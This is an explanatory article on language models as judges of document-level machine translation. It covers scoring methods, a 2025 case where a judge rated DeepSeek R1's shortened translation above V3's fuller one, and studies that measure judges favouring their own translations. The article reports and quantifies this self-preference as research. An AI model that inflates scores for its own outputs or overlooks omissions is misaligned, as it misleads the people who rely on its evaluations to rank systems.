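# Language models as judges of document-level machine translation: self-preference and errors related to length

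## How a language model scores a translated document

For most of the history of machine translation, software translated one sentence at a time, and researchers tested it by comparing each output sentence with a human translation. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, can translate a whole article in one pass, which is called document-level translation. Checking the result by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score a translation, compare it with another, or mark its errors.

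Researchers have reported two faults in language models that judge translations. A judge may favour its own translations (self-preference), and it may score a shortened translation above a complete one, as happened in a 2025 comparison of two DeepSeek models. To understand either fault, readers need to know what a judge receives, what it returns, and how its output is used to rank translation systems.

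### Why sentence metrics fit documents badly

Sentences in a document depend on each other. In *Fine-Grained and Multi-Dimensional Metrics for Document-Level Machine Translation*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a small open model translate a Chinese text about a tea fair in Hunan province, once in chunks of three sentences and once in a single pass. The chunked version has "Hunan" in some places and "Lake South", the literal meaning of the characters, in another. The single-pass version has "Hunan" throughout.

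BLEU, the oldest metric still in wide use, scored the chunked version almost 12 points higher. BLEU counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference, which is a human translation of the same text. It therefore rewards matching the reference's wording, but a single reference contains only one of many good wordings. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Document-level Translation*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that LLMs make this problem worse because their translations vary so much, and that commissioning several references per document is too expensive to be a solution.

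Learned metrics, which are models trained on human ratings to output a quality score, can look past exact wording. COMET, one of the best known, turns the source, the translation and the reference into numerical vectors and uses them to predict the score a human would give. But it takes one sentence of each, and its document version, d-COMET, keeps that design. Vernikos, Thompson and Mathur (2022), in *Embarrassingly Easy Document-Level MT Metrics*, feed the model the two preceding sentences as context for ambiguous words, then discard them and score only the current sentence. Across four metrics, the document versions tracked human ratings better than the sentence versions in 18 of 24 comparisons. d-COMET still needs matching sentences, though, and *Doc2FRC* (2026), a study of translation in chunks, concludes that it "essentially remains sentence-level".

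If an LLM translates the third and fourth sentences of a ten-sentence source as one, the translation has nine sentences, and pairing them with the source by position mismatches every sentence after the merge. Guo and colleagues name this as the main practical obstacle to using d-COMET, which needs the source, translation and reference split into equal numbers of aligned sentences.

Giving the metric the whole document at once also fails, because metrics accept only a limited amount of text. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that COMET accepts 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) per input, and that MetricX, a learned metric from Google, accepts 1,536 across all its inputs. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) found that most such metrics hold steady up to about 256 source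 tokens and decline rapidly after that. Even when translations were short enough for MetricX, Wang and colleagues found that it was only weakly sensitive to the deletion of one or two sentences. They instead split the translation into sentences, align these with the source automatically, and give the worst possible score to any sentence without a match.

An LLM judge needs no alignment and has room for both texts. That is most of its appeal here.

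### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

The prompt names the two languages and contains the source text, the translation, and an instruction about what to assess and how to format the answer. Some prompts also include a reference translation or a few worked examples. Scoring without a reference is called quality estimation (QE). A script then extracts a number, a letter or a list from the model's reply.

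The simplest output is a single score. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) introduced the GEMBA prompt, whose scale runs from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). Kocmi and Federmann sent each segment, the usual test-set unit of one or a few sentences, in a separate request and averaged the scores for each translation system. Without a reference, GPT-4 gave exactly 95 to about 60% of all segments. A 95 is therefore little guide to the quality of a single segment, but better systems received more 95s, and the averages still separated the systems.

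Some researchers now ask language models to score whole documents. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT models rated 500 English–Spanish documents from 1 to 5 on meaning, fluency and completeness. The stated reason for using language models is that standard metrics do not support texts of that length.

A judge can also choose between two translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) shows the model a source with translations A and B and accepts A, B or tie as an answer. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works with single sentences and asks the model to choose separately for faithfulness, fluency and consistency of style. With this method, the model doesn't have to apply a 100-point scale consistently, but it needs many more requests, since eight candidate translations make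 28 pairs.

When a judge chooses between two translations, its verdict can depend on which comes first, a problem called position bias. Wu and colleagues measured it on about 200 paragraph-length texts in each of two directions, English–Chinese and English–Russian. Swapping the order changed the verdict in roughly 10 to 18% of pairs with GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash as judges, and in 30 to 54% with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The prompt already included an instruction to ignore order and length, which evidently is not enough to remove the bias. The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders and combine the results. If a judge picks whichever text comes first, each translation wins once and the two verdicts cancel. Guo and colleagues advise randomizing the order when researchers run a comparison only once, and averaging over repeated runs because a model's answers vary.

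The most detailed output is a list of errors. *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) introduces AutoMQM, a prompting method in which the model returns error spans, the stretches of text it marks as wrong, each with a severity and a category. A program then computes a score from the list, so a developer can see which words lowered the score. The prompt must include worked examples, because without them the PaLM models in that study tended to produce lists that were uninformative or hard to parse. The prompt in *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) uses the same three examples for every language pair.

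### Adding up an MQM score

The arithmetic comes from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which professional translators mark errors by type and severity, and each error adds a penalty to the score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set the usual weights of 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Minor punctuation errors add 0.1, and a segment too garbled to count as a translation gets 25. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart. Annotators see the full document but mark at most five errors per segment, so a segment's score runs from 0 (perfect) to 25. A system's score is the average over its segments.

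One of the built-in examples in GEMBA-MQM serves to show the sum. A customer-service agent apologises, in English, for needing the account holder's permission to discuss an order. The German translation has four errors:

| Error | Type | Severity | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "involvement" | mistranslation (an English word in the German sentence) | major | 5 |
| "the account holder" | omission | major | 5 |
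| "wäre" | grammar | minor | 1 |
| "dir" | register (the informal "you") | minor | 1 |
| | | **Total** | **12** |

Some papers put a minus sign in front of the score so that higher is better. A judge that misses the omission gives a score of 7 instead of 12. Omissions are hard to mark with this method because an error span normally covers words in the translation, and the missing words are not there. The example quotes them from the source instead.

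The weights and the cap of five errors are meant for short segments. When a judge reads forty sentences at once and returns one list of errors, the evaluator has to decide what to divide the total by and whether a cap still makes sense. Focus Sentence Prompting avoids both decisions by showing the judge the full document but asking about one translated sentence at a time.

### How researchers test a judge

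Most people who run an automatic metric want to know which of two systems is better. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, therefore tested metrics on that decision directly. System ranking accuracy (they call it pairwise accuracy) is the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as human ratings do:

accuracy = pairs in the same order as the human ratings ÷ all pairs

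Take three systems with invented scores:

| System | Human MQM penalty (lower is better) | Judge's score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 88 |
| B | 3.0 | 90 |
| C | 5.0 | 80 |

Humans and the judge agree on two of the three pairs, ranking both A and B above C. Humans prefer A to B, but the judge prefers B to A. The judge's accuracy is therefore 2/3, or 67%, whereas coin-flipping would average 50%. Suppose that B runs on the same model as the judge, and that the judge adds three points to translations by its own model. Without the bonus, B would score 87, A would lead, and accuracy would be 100%.

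On test data from the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), Kocmi and Federmann found that GPT-4, given a reference translation, ranked 89.8% of system pairs in the same order as human MQM ratings, compared with 83.9% for COMET and 70.8% for BLEU. Each segment was scored without its context. GPT-4 was slightly behind the best learned metrics on individual segments, but it could still rank systems well because a system's score averages about 2,000 segments per language pair, and random errors mostly cancel over that many. A steady preference for one system's output would not cancel, however large the test set.

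Plain accuracy penalizes a metric as much for swapping two systems that human ratings barely separate as for swapping the best and the worst. Soft pairwise accuracy, the official system-level measure at WMT in 2024, replaces the right-or-wrong count with a graded one based on statistical significance. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024), which introduced the measure, found it more stable than plain accuracy when there are fewer systems or annotations.

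Researchers test a judge that lists errors by checking whether it marks the same errors as experts. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, ran GEMBA-MQM on GPT-5.4 over English–Russian segments. It found about 25% of the errors that professional linguists had marked, while another linguist found 47%. With different instructions and carefully chosen examples, the same model found about 52%, at similar precision. Results for GPT-5.4 as a judge therefore depend partly on the prompt.

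All of this assumes that human ratings capture what matters in a document, which is doubtful. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) assembled English–Korean documents from segments translated by different systems, so that style and terms shifted from one segment to the next. Professional annotators, who scored each segment with the whole document in view, gave these mixed documents statistically the same scores as coherent translations. So did 14 automatic metrics, including two LLM judges. Yet when readers saw matched passages and had to pick the one by a single translator, they were right 87.3% of the time. Readers could see the difference, but the scoring form had no place to record it. Close agreement with such ratings therefore shows that a document judge can score segments, but not that it can tell whether a document is coherent.

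### GPT-4 as a document judge

The tea-fair text comes from the study that did most to spell out how GPT-4 could judge whole documents. Sun and colleagues had five small open models translate between English and both German and Chinese, and gave GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) 70 documents per direction to assess. The documents in the test set averaged about 225 tokens, which is a paragraph or two. GPT-4 assessed four things:

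- fluency, on a scale from 1 to 5;
- content errors, meaning mistranslations, omissions and additions;
- lexical cohesion errors, such as vocabulary that disrupts the flow;
- grammatical cohesion errors, such as faulty pronouns and conjunctions.

For everything except fluency, GPT-4 listed the mistakes and the score was the length of the list.

Sun and colleagues preferred GPT-4's assessments to BLEU because, they argued, BLEU cannot measure coherence and so ranked the translations wrongly. When the model Vicuna-7B translated between English and Chinese, translating in chunks of three sentences scored 33.4 on BLEU, against 28.5 for translating the document in a single pass. GPT-4 rated the single pass higher, with fluency of 4.04 against 3.64 and 4.40 content errors per document against 4.97. Because this disagreement could not show which metric was wrong, Sun and colleagues also read the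 translations themselves and asked human evaluators whether they agreed with GPT-4's assessments. The evaluators agreed about 95% of the time. This test is lenient, because someone checking a ready-made list of errors will spot a false entry more easily than a missing one.

GPT-4 judged fluency from the translation alone, without the source or the reference, and a text that has lost a paragraph can read as smoothly as a complete one. It judged content errors with the reference available, but every error on its list counted the same, so a missing paragraph listed as one error would count no more than a single wrong word.

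## The 2025 example of a shortened translation that scored higher

In April 2025, Guo and colleagues at Huawei's translation centre published a table with two English translations of a Chinese text and the score an LLM judge gave each. One translation came from DeepSeek's V3, an ordinary language model, and the other from DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. V3's translation was nearly as long as the reference. R1's was far shorter and had what Guo and colleagues called "obvious omissions", but the judge gave it 8.5 and V3's translation 8.

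Guo and colleagues present this example as part of a wider pattern. In their experiments, reasoning models were more prone to omissions on longer texts, yet an LLM judge scored their translations above those of ordinary models. They give no figures for the wider pattern, so readers can examine only the table.

### How much R1 left out

The text is a TED talk, *Music is medicine, music is sanity* (Gupta, 2010). Gupta, a violinist with the Los Angeles Philharmonic, describes a violin lesson he gave to Nathaniel Ayers, a homeless musician with schizophrenia. The talk was in English, so the Chinese "source" is itself a translation and the "reference" is what Gupta said on stage.

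Guo and colleagues give the lengths in tokens, but these are evidently words. Without notes such as "(Applause)", Gupta's transcript has 875 words and four free-standing dashes, which makes exactly the 879 in the table. Dividing each translation's length by 879 gives its length ratio:

| Version | Length | Length ratio | Quoted opening and closing | Rest of the talk | Judge's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
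| Reference | 879 | 1.00 | 96 | about 780 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 802 | 0.91 | 109 | about 690 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 525 | 0.60 | 84 | about 440 | 8.5 |

Some translations use fewer words to say the same thing, so a ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean that 40% of the content is missing. Guo and colleagues print only the opening and closing of each version, about a tenth of the talk. In those passages, R1's version is terse but translates every sentence of the Chinese and loses almost nothing. Where V3's version has a newspaper columnist "walking down the streets of Los Angeles", R1's has him "walking downtown". R1's version also omits a repeated "thank you" and shortens "the streets of Skid Row" to "Skid Row". A preference for R1 would be defensible on these passages alone.

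R1's translation is even closer to the original in places. For example, it says Gupta made music "with" Ayers, as Gupta himself said in English, while the Chinese has "for". The transcript may have been in R1's training data, which is a risk with any public talk.

Most of the missing words must therefore come from the middle, where Gupta describes Ayers's breakdown, his refusal of treatment and the lesson itself. R1's quoted passages are about an eighth shorter than the reference. If R1 had translated the middle just as concisely, that section would have about 685 words, some 240 more than it does. V3 is wordier than the reference in the quoted passages, and comparing R1 with V3 instead gives a smaller shortfall of about 90 words. Concise wording therefore doesn't account for roughly 90 to 240 of the missing words, or about one to three paragraphs of the talk.

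This estimate is crude, since the opening and closing may not be typical of the whole text, but it fits the statement that R1 dropped content. V3 may have dropped some too, because its middle is about 90 words shorter than the reference's even though its quoted passages are longer.

### What the two scores can show

The example covers one document, and the two scores differ by half a point. Guo and colleagues don't name the judge where they give the scores, and they don't include its prompt or say whether it was given the reference. They report no human scores for the two translations. They also report no repeated runs, though they recommend averaging over several, so a second run might reverse the order.

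Even a tie would be troubling, though. If R1's translation really omitted a paragraph or more, a judge that checked for completeness should have scored it clearly below V3's, and random variation of half a point wouldn't hide a large penalty. The example suggests that a judge can fail to penalize missing content, but it is much weaker evidence that judges prefer shortened translations.

As it stands, the example also provides little evidence about self-preference, because how to interpret it depends on which model was the judge. Guo and colleagues mention GPT-4 and DeepSeek as the usual judges. If R1 was the judge, it favoured its own translation; if V3 was, it marked its own down; and if GPT-4 was, neither translation was its own.

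Guo and colleagues make a separate claim about self-preference. They write that when GPT-4 and DeepSeek each translate a document and then judge both versions, each tends to rate its own higher, while human evaluators might find the two comparable. They offer this as an illustration, citing Wataoka and colleagues, and report no experiment of their own. The word "might" leaves open whether the judges are biased, because a judge that prefers its own translation is biased only if that translation is no better.

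The two claims raise three questions, and each needs a different experiment:

- Does a judge favour its own output? Researchers can give the same translations to judges from several makers and compare the verdicts with human ratings.
- Does a judge miss errors because the input is long? Here the test is to score one translation both whole and in pieces. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) did this and found that judges miss many errors in long documents.
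- Does a judge notice missing content at all, even in a short text? Deleting known sentences from a good translation would show it.

In the DeepSeek example, all three could be at work at once.

### Why translations of long documents lose content

Translation models often leave text out when the input is long, so it matters if a judge misses omissions. *Investigating Length Issues in Document-level Machine Translation* (Peng, Bawden and Yvon, 2025) measures how translation quality changes with input length. Peng and colleagues cut the same English TED talks into pieces ranging from single sentences to about 2,000 tokens, and had two models translate the pieces into French. NLLB is a small dedicated translation model with 600 million parameters, and TowerBase is a language model with 7 billion parameters, built on Llama 2. They then rejoined the translated pieces and scored complete talks,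 so that the scores for every piece size covered the same text.

The results for the 2014 talks are typical. BLEU's length factor lowers the score when a translation is shorter than the reference, and a factor of 1.00 means no reduction.

| Size of each input | NLLB: BLEU | NLLB: length factor | TowerBase: BLEU | TowerBase: length factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sentence | 45.1 | 0.97 | 43.4 | 0.98 |
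| 256 tokens | 33.9 | 0.82 | 44.0 | 0.96 |
| 512 tokens | 14.6 | 0.44 | 42.9 | 0.96 |
| 1,024 tokens | 8.8 | 0.56 | 38.5 | 0.98 |
| 2,048 tokens | – | – | 24.0 | 0.97 |

NLLB's translations became far too short. For a single text, a factor of 0.44 corresponds to an output about 55% as long as the reference. TowerBase's translations kept their length but became repetitive. Peng and colleagues found a long repeated passage in 1% of them at 256 tokens and in 64% at 2,048. So a translation can have a normal length ratio and still lack content, because repeated text makes up the missing length.

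A sentence's position in the input also affected its score. Peng and colleagues took sentences from the final part of long talks and changed the size of the input pieces, so that the same sentence came early in one input and late in another. In nearly all comparisons, the sentence scored higher on COMET when it came early. Because the sentences were identical, their difficulty can't explain the lower scores.

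Training data offers part of an explanation. Few training texts reach two thousand tokens, so a model gets little training on late positions. Peng and colleagues retrained NLLB and TowerBase so that all positions came up equally often. NLLB's long translations improved somewhat, but TowerBase's hardly changed, which they attribute to its earlier training on mostly isolated sentences. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a study of classical texts and their translations, cites a related finding by Bai and colleagues that the lengths in a model's fine-tuning data limit how much text it can reliably produce. Splitting a long task into smaller ones gets around the limit.

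Peng and colleagues worked with one language pair, one kind of text and two fairly small models, neither of which reasons before it answers. In their tests, quality fell towards the end of the input, whereas R1's closing lines are intact and the loss is in the middle. R1 seems to have condensed the talk, which is a different failure from stopping early or getting stuck in a loop.

Some evidence suggests that other language models also condense. *DelTA* (2024) found that a model left out more source sentences as it received more of them at once, and suggested that LLMs treat a large input as one connected text instead of a series of sentences to translate. Wang and colleagues had seven open models translate a Chinese novel into English in pieces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, they saw an extreme case in which EuroLLM-9B wrote an English summary instead of a translation.

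Most of the seven models did much worse at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues traced much of the decline to unmatched sentences, meaning omitted or added content. Their count probably understates omissions, because when they deleted 10% of the sentences from test translations, the method found only 5.8% unmatched. Qwen2.5-72B was the exception, staying fairly stable throughout and improving slightly up to 4,000 tokens.

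Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents*, tested GPT-4o-mini and two small open models. For the ten longest documents, translations made in a single pass were clearly shorter than the references. The gap shrank when a model translated one segment at a time, whether or not it could see the earlier segments. This is indirect evidence of omissions, because Hu and colleagues inferred them from length and had no human evaluators check for them.

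Newer and larger models still have this problem. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, used nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3, and report that LLMs are prone to significant omissions on inputs above about 4,000 tokens. They therefore split literary texts into parts of about 2,000 words and checked whether each translation was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the source length, which all of them were. In the DeepSeek example, a similar rule would have flagged R1, with a length ratio of 0.60, and passed V3, at 0.91.

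Cutting the text into single sentences would be even safer for completeness, but all nine models scored lower when they worked segment by segment than when they translated the 2,000-word parts in one pass. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 83.4 out of 100 segment by segment and 90.0 in one pass. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Focus Sentence Prompting, so these scores are subject to any faults in that judge.

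Gupta's talk has fewer than 900 words, well below the length at which Tan and colleagues saw models drop content, and V3 translated it at nearly full length. The talk's length alone therefore can't explain R1's omissions. R1 itself, or how Guo and colleagues ran it, must have contributed.

It is hard to tell whether reasoning is the cause. *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?* (2025) compared the two DeepSeek models on short texts translated from English to Chinese. Their COMET scores were practically the same, 87.50 for R1 and 87.76 for V3, although R1 generated about 485 tokens per text and V3 about 30. R1 is also not always concise, since *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025) found it verbose when translating into Chinese. Neither result covers long documents translated into English.

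*From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) reports an audit in which omissions were a serious problem even though the models did little or no reasoning. GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) and Grok 4.3 (xAI) translated 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali, with reasoning switched off or, for Gemini, set to its minimum. A panel of LLM judges then labelled the errors in the translations that differed most from three human versions, and omission or truncation was among the main types of major error. Half the passages had 34 words or fewer, but the models received them in batches of about 3,000 tokens, so length may still have had an effect. The count also excludes any omissions that the panel missed.

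## How strongly judges favour their own translations

According to Guo and colleagues, GPT-4 and DeepSeek each tend to prefer their own translation of a document. The simplest measure of this preference is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own translation. But a judge with a high win rate isn't necessarily biased, because its translations may be better.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the rate at which a judge picks its own answers is misleading about its bias. Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers to general instructions with those of Llama-3.1-70B and picked its own 52.3% of the time. The standard, which combined the verdicts of three other models, favoured Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. Llama looked neutral because it picked its own answers half the time, but it overrated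 itself, since the standard favoured its answers only 45.5% of the time.

When judges score translations instead of choosing between them, a lenient judge can look biased towards its own translations next to a stricter judge, even though it gives high scores to all translations.

### Separating severity from self-preference

Take two models, A and B, that translate the same texts and then score both sets of translations. The scores are invented:

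| Judge | A's translations | B's translations | Judge's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 92 | 84 | 88 |
| Model B | 78 | 78 | 78 |

Model A scores its own translations 92 and model B's 84, while model B scores both sets 78. The 14-point gap between the judges on A's translations can't all be self-preference, unless B also favours itself, because A also scores B's translations higher than B does. Subtracting each judge's average removes the difference in severity, leaving A's scores at +4 for itself and −4 for B, and B's scores at 0 for both. So A prefers its own translations by 8 points, and B rates the two systems equally.

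It is tempting to conclude that A is biased and B is fair, but the opposite fits the scores just as well. If A's translations really are 8 points better, A is right, and B has raised its own by 8 points to make the two look equal. Settling this takes an outside measure of quality, such as human scores:

A's self-preference = (A's score for A − A's score for B) − (human score for A − human score for B)

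The formula for B is the same with the letters swapped. Three possible human results lead to three different conclusions:

| Human raters' verdict | A's self-preference | B's self-preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The systems are equal | 8 | 0 |
| A is 4 points better | 4 | 4 |
| A is 8 points better | 0 | 8 |

The two biases add up to 8 in every row because their total depends only on the judges' scores. Human scores are needed to work out each judge's share. The formula uses only the difference between the two human scores, so it doesn't matter how severe the human raters are. It also assumes that one point means the same to the raters as to the judges, so the result does depend on the raters' scale.

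### Comparing a model's rank with its peers' ranking

Human ratings are expensive, so Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, used other language models as the outside measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each translated a set of texts and then scored all three translations from 1 to 6, without a reference. Xu and colleagues converted each judge's scores for a text into ranks, which removes much of the effect of severity because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranks.

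A model's self-bias is its average rank by its own judgement minus its average rank from the two other judges. First place is rank 1, so a negative value means the model ranks itself better than the other judges rank it.

In the main experiment, each judge also wrote the texts. These were short or medium-length passages in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, and the models translated them into English:

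| System | Rank from Gemini | Rank from GPT-4.1 | Rank from Claude | Self-bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

For Gemini, the calculation is 1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457) ÷ 2 = −0.261. This is as if Gemini had ranked its own translation one place higher in about one of every four texts.

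Each of the three judges ranks its own system first. All three rankings could be correct, because each judge scored translations of source texts it had written itself, and a model may be best at translating its own writing. If the judges had scored the same texts, at most one ranking could be correct.

Xu and colleagues therefore tested the two roles separately. They isolated the effect of writing the texts by scoring the translations with MetricX, a learned metric, and the effect of judging by using 200 human-written sentences per language direction from FLORES-200, a standard test set.

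| Set-up | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model writes the texts, MetricX scores | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Model writes the texts and judges | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Model only judges, into English | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Model only judges, out of English | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Only the last two rows apply to ordinary evaluation, where people write the source text. For translations into English, all three judges ranked their own work clearly better than their peers ranked it. For translations out of English, the effect was close to zero, and GPT-4.1 and Claude ranked their own work slightly worse than their peers did.

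Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing a test and from judging it compound each other. For all three models, the combined bias is larger than the bias from writing alone, but only for Claude is it also larger than the bias from judging alone. For GPT-4.1 it is clearly smaller. They warn that the judge-only results aren't directly comparable, because the texts differ. For the same reason, the figures can't show how much each role adds.

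They attribute the advantage of writing the test to repetitive text. A model uses a narrow set of patterns when it writes in a language it knows poorly. In Aymara and Bemba, 22.3% of Gemini's texts contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones repeats a single word dozens of times, but Gemini translated it as a clean English paragraph. In general, Gemini repaired its own faulty texts somewhat more often than the other models did.

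More varied texts reduced the bias, but only in part. From each model's 200 texts per language, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 that most resembled the model's other texts with the 50 that resembled them least:

| Set-up | Texts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetricX scores | Most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| MetricX scores | Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
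| Model judges | Most alike | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Model judges | Most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

When the models were the judges, varied texts reduced Gemini's bias the most and barely changed GPT-4.1's. Claude's bias remained large, and repetitive sources can't explain it because Claude had produced no badly repetitive texts. They also can't explain the FLORES results, because people wrote those sentences.

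For languages with plenty of training data, the measured bias is much smaller. In a test of Chinese-to-English translation, Gemini gave its own translations an average of 6.000 out of 6 and those of each of the other two models 5.998. GPT-4.1 gave its own 5.987 and the others 5.980 and 5.986. Claude's margin was wider. It gave its own 5.633 and the others 5.584 and 5.542.

Xu and colleagues point out that a judge has little room to favour any system when nearly every translation gets full marks. The Chinese result therefore doesn't show that these judges would be impartial on texts hard enough to reveal differences between the systems. This gap in the evidence matters because most research on document-level translation uses well-resourced languages like Chinese.

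### When the peers are biased too

Using peers as the standard has another weakness, as the invented example shows. When GPT-4.1 moves its own translation up to first place, Gemini's can drop in the ranking. Gemini then looks biased merely because it disagrees with GPT-4.1.

Ties make this worse. Ranks of 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6, but each judge's ranks in the first table add up to between 4.1 and 4.5. The judges must therefore often give several translations the same score, and tied translations must share the better rank.

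Suppose that three equally good systems act as judges. Two are fair and always rate all three systems equal, so they give each one rank 1. The third always ranks itself first and the other two second. Its self-bias is 1 − 1 = 0, while each fair judge's is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The two fair judges therefore appear biased, while the only biased judge does not.

Real judges don't always tie, but their ties do affect the published figures. Subtracting each judge's average rank first, as in the invented example, leaves Gemini's self-bias at −0.26, but strengthens GPT-4.1's from −0.29 to −0.40 and weakens Claude's from −0.55 to −0.44. All three still favour themselves, but Claude is no longer an outlier.

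Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they use peer consensus in place of human rankings. They defend this choice by noting that self-bias persists when MetricX is used for scoring. This result supports the finding about models that write their own tests, but it does not check the judges' rankings of the FLORES translations.

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this measure to newer models. They reversed the sign, so that a positive value means self-preference, and divided by the number of models to get a percentage. They used their Last Translation Benchmark, a collection of texts, 19 words long on average, that most leading translation models fail to translate correctly. They also had models judge each translation only against rules that a person wrote for that text. One rule rejects a Czech word for "nurse" that implies a woman, because the nurses in the sentence are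 men.

| Judge | General quality score | Check against rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 | 27.6% | 8.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 19.9% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.8% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 9.7% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −8.3% | −8.9% |

Five of the six judges favoured their own translations when they gave a general score, and all five did so less when they checked specific rules. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appears biased against itself on the rank-based measure. This is odd, because it gave its own translations an average of 95.4 out of 100 and those of the next-best machine system 87.5. It may deserve much of this lead, since human annotators also placed it well ahead of the other machine systems they rated. Ties may partly explain the rank-based result.

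### Win rates against a gold standard

Chen and colleagues keep the win rate but subtract an estimate of what it should be. They call the result the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge:

DBG score = judge's win rate for its own outputs − gold win rate for the same outputs

The gold win rate comes from the combined verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In the example at the start of this section, Qwen's DBG score is 52.3 − 54.5 = −2.2 points and Llama's is 50.0 − 45.5 = +4.5.

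The score rests on a simple model of choice. Let δ be the real difference in quality between two outputs and b the judge's bias toward its own. The judge picks its own output with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). For a small bias, the difference between the two is roughly

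σ(δ) × (1 − σ(δ)) × b

With evenly matched systems, this is 0.25 × b. If one system should win 90% of the time, it is 0.09 × b. The same bias therefore produces a much smaller DBG score when the systems differ a lot in quality.

Random errors are a bigger problem for the DBG score. A judge that chooses at random picks its own output half the time, so if that output deserves to win only 10% of comparisons, the score is +40 points without any self-preference. Chen and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B and found DBG scores of 41.7 points for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. They conclude that larger models are less biased, but the smallest model's score may be high because it can't tell good answers from bad.

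Most of these experiments use general instructions, but in one part the judges compared English translations of 500 German texts from the 2019 WMT news task, seeing each pair in both orders. Chen and colleagues report that the results resemble those for general instructions. They give one figure for translation, a DBG score of 2.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B when paired with Qwen2.5-7B. The same Llama model reached 25.6 points in one pairing on general instructions.

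An effect of 2.5 points is hard to tell from zero, because a win rate over 500 texts has a standard error of about 2 points. The gold standard is also imprecise. On 100 general instructions, its verdicts matched those of human annotators 74 times. Llama-3.1-70B received 66% of the wins over a smaller Llama model under the gold standard and 63% under the human annotators. Chen and colleagues did not run this check for translations.

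They also tested whether reasoning makes a judge fairer, again with general instructions. One reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from R1, had a DBG score of 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. This gives no reason to expect reasoning models to be more impartial, although the difference is small.

### Adding human scores

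Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, do what the invented example calls for and include human scores. They also drop the assumption that humans and judges use the same scale. Their statistical model, a linear regression, breaks each score from a judge into parts:

judge's score = constant + severity + β × human score + γ (if the output is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from another model by the same maker) + error

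Severity raises or lowers all of a judge's scores. The factor β measures how strongly the judge's scores change with differences that humans see. The two remaining terms, γ for self-preference and λ for family bias, are the ones of interest. The full model also adjusts for the aspect of quality being rated, such as completeness or faithfulness.

In an example, Spiliopoulou and colleagues set β to 0.8 and γ to 0.25 and leave out the other terms. If humans score two outputs 0.5 each, the judge scores the other model's output 0.40 and its own 0.65. The 0.25 bonus can make the two models look equal when the judge's outputs are worse, while the gap in scores exaggerates the bias when the judge's outputs are better.

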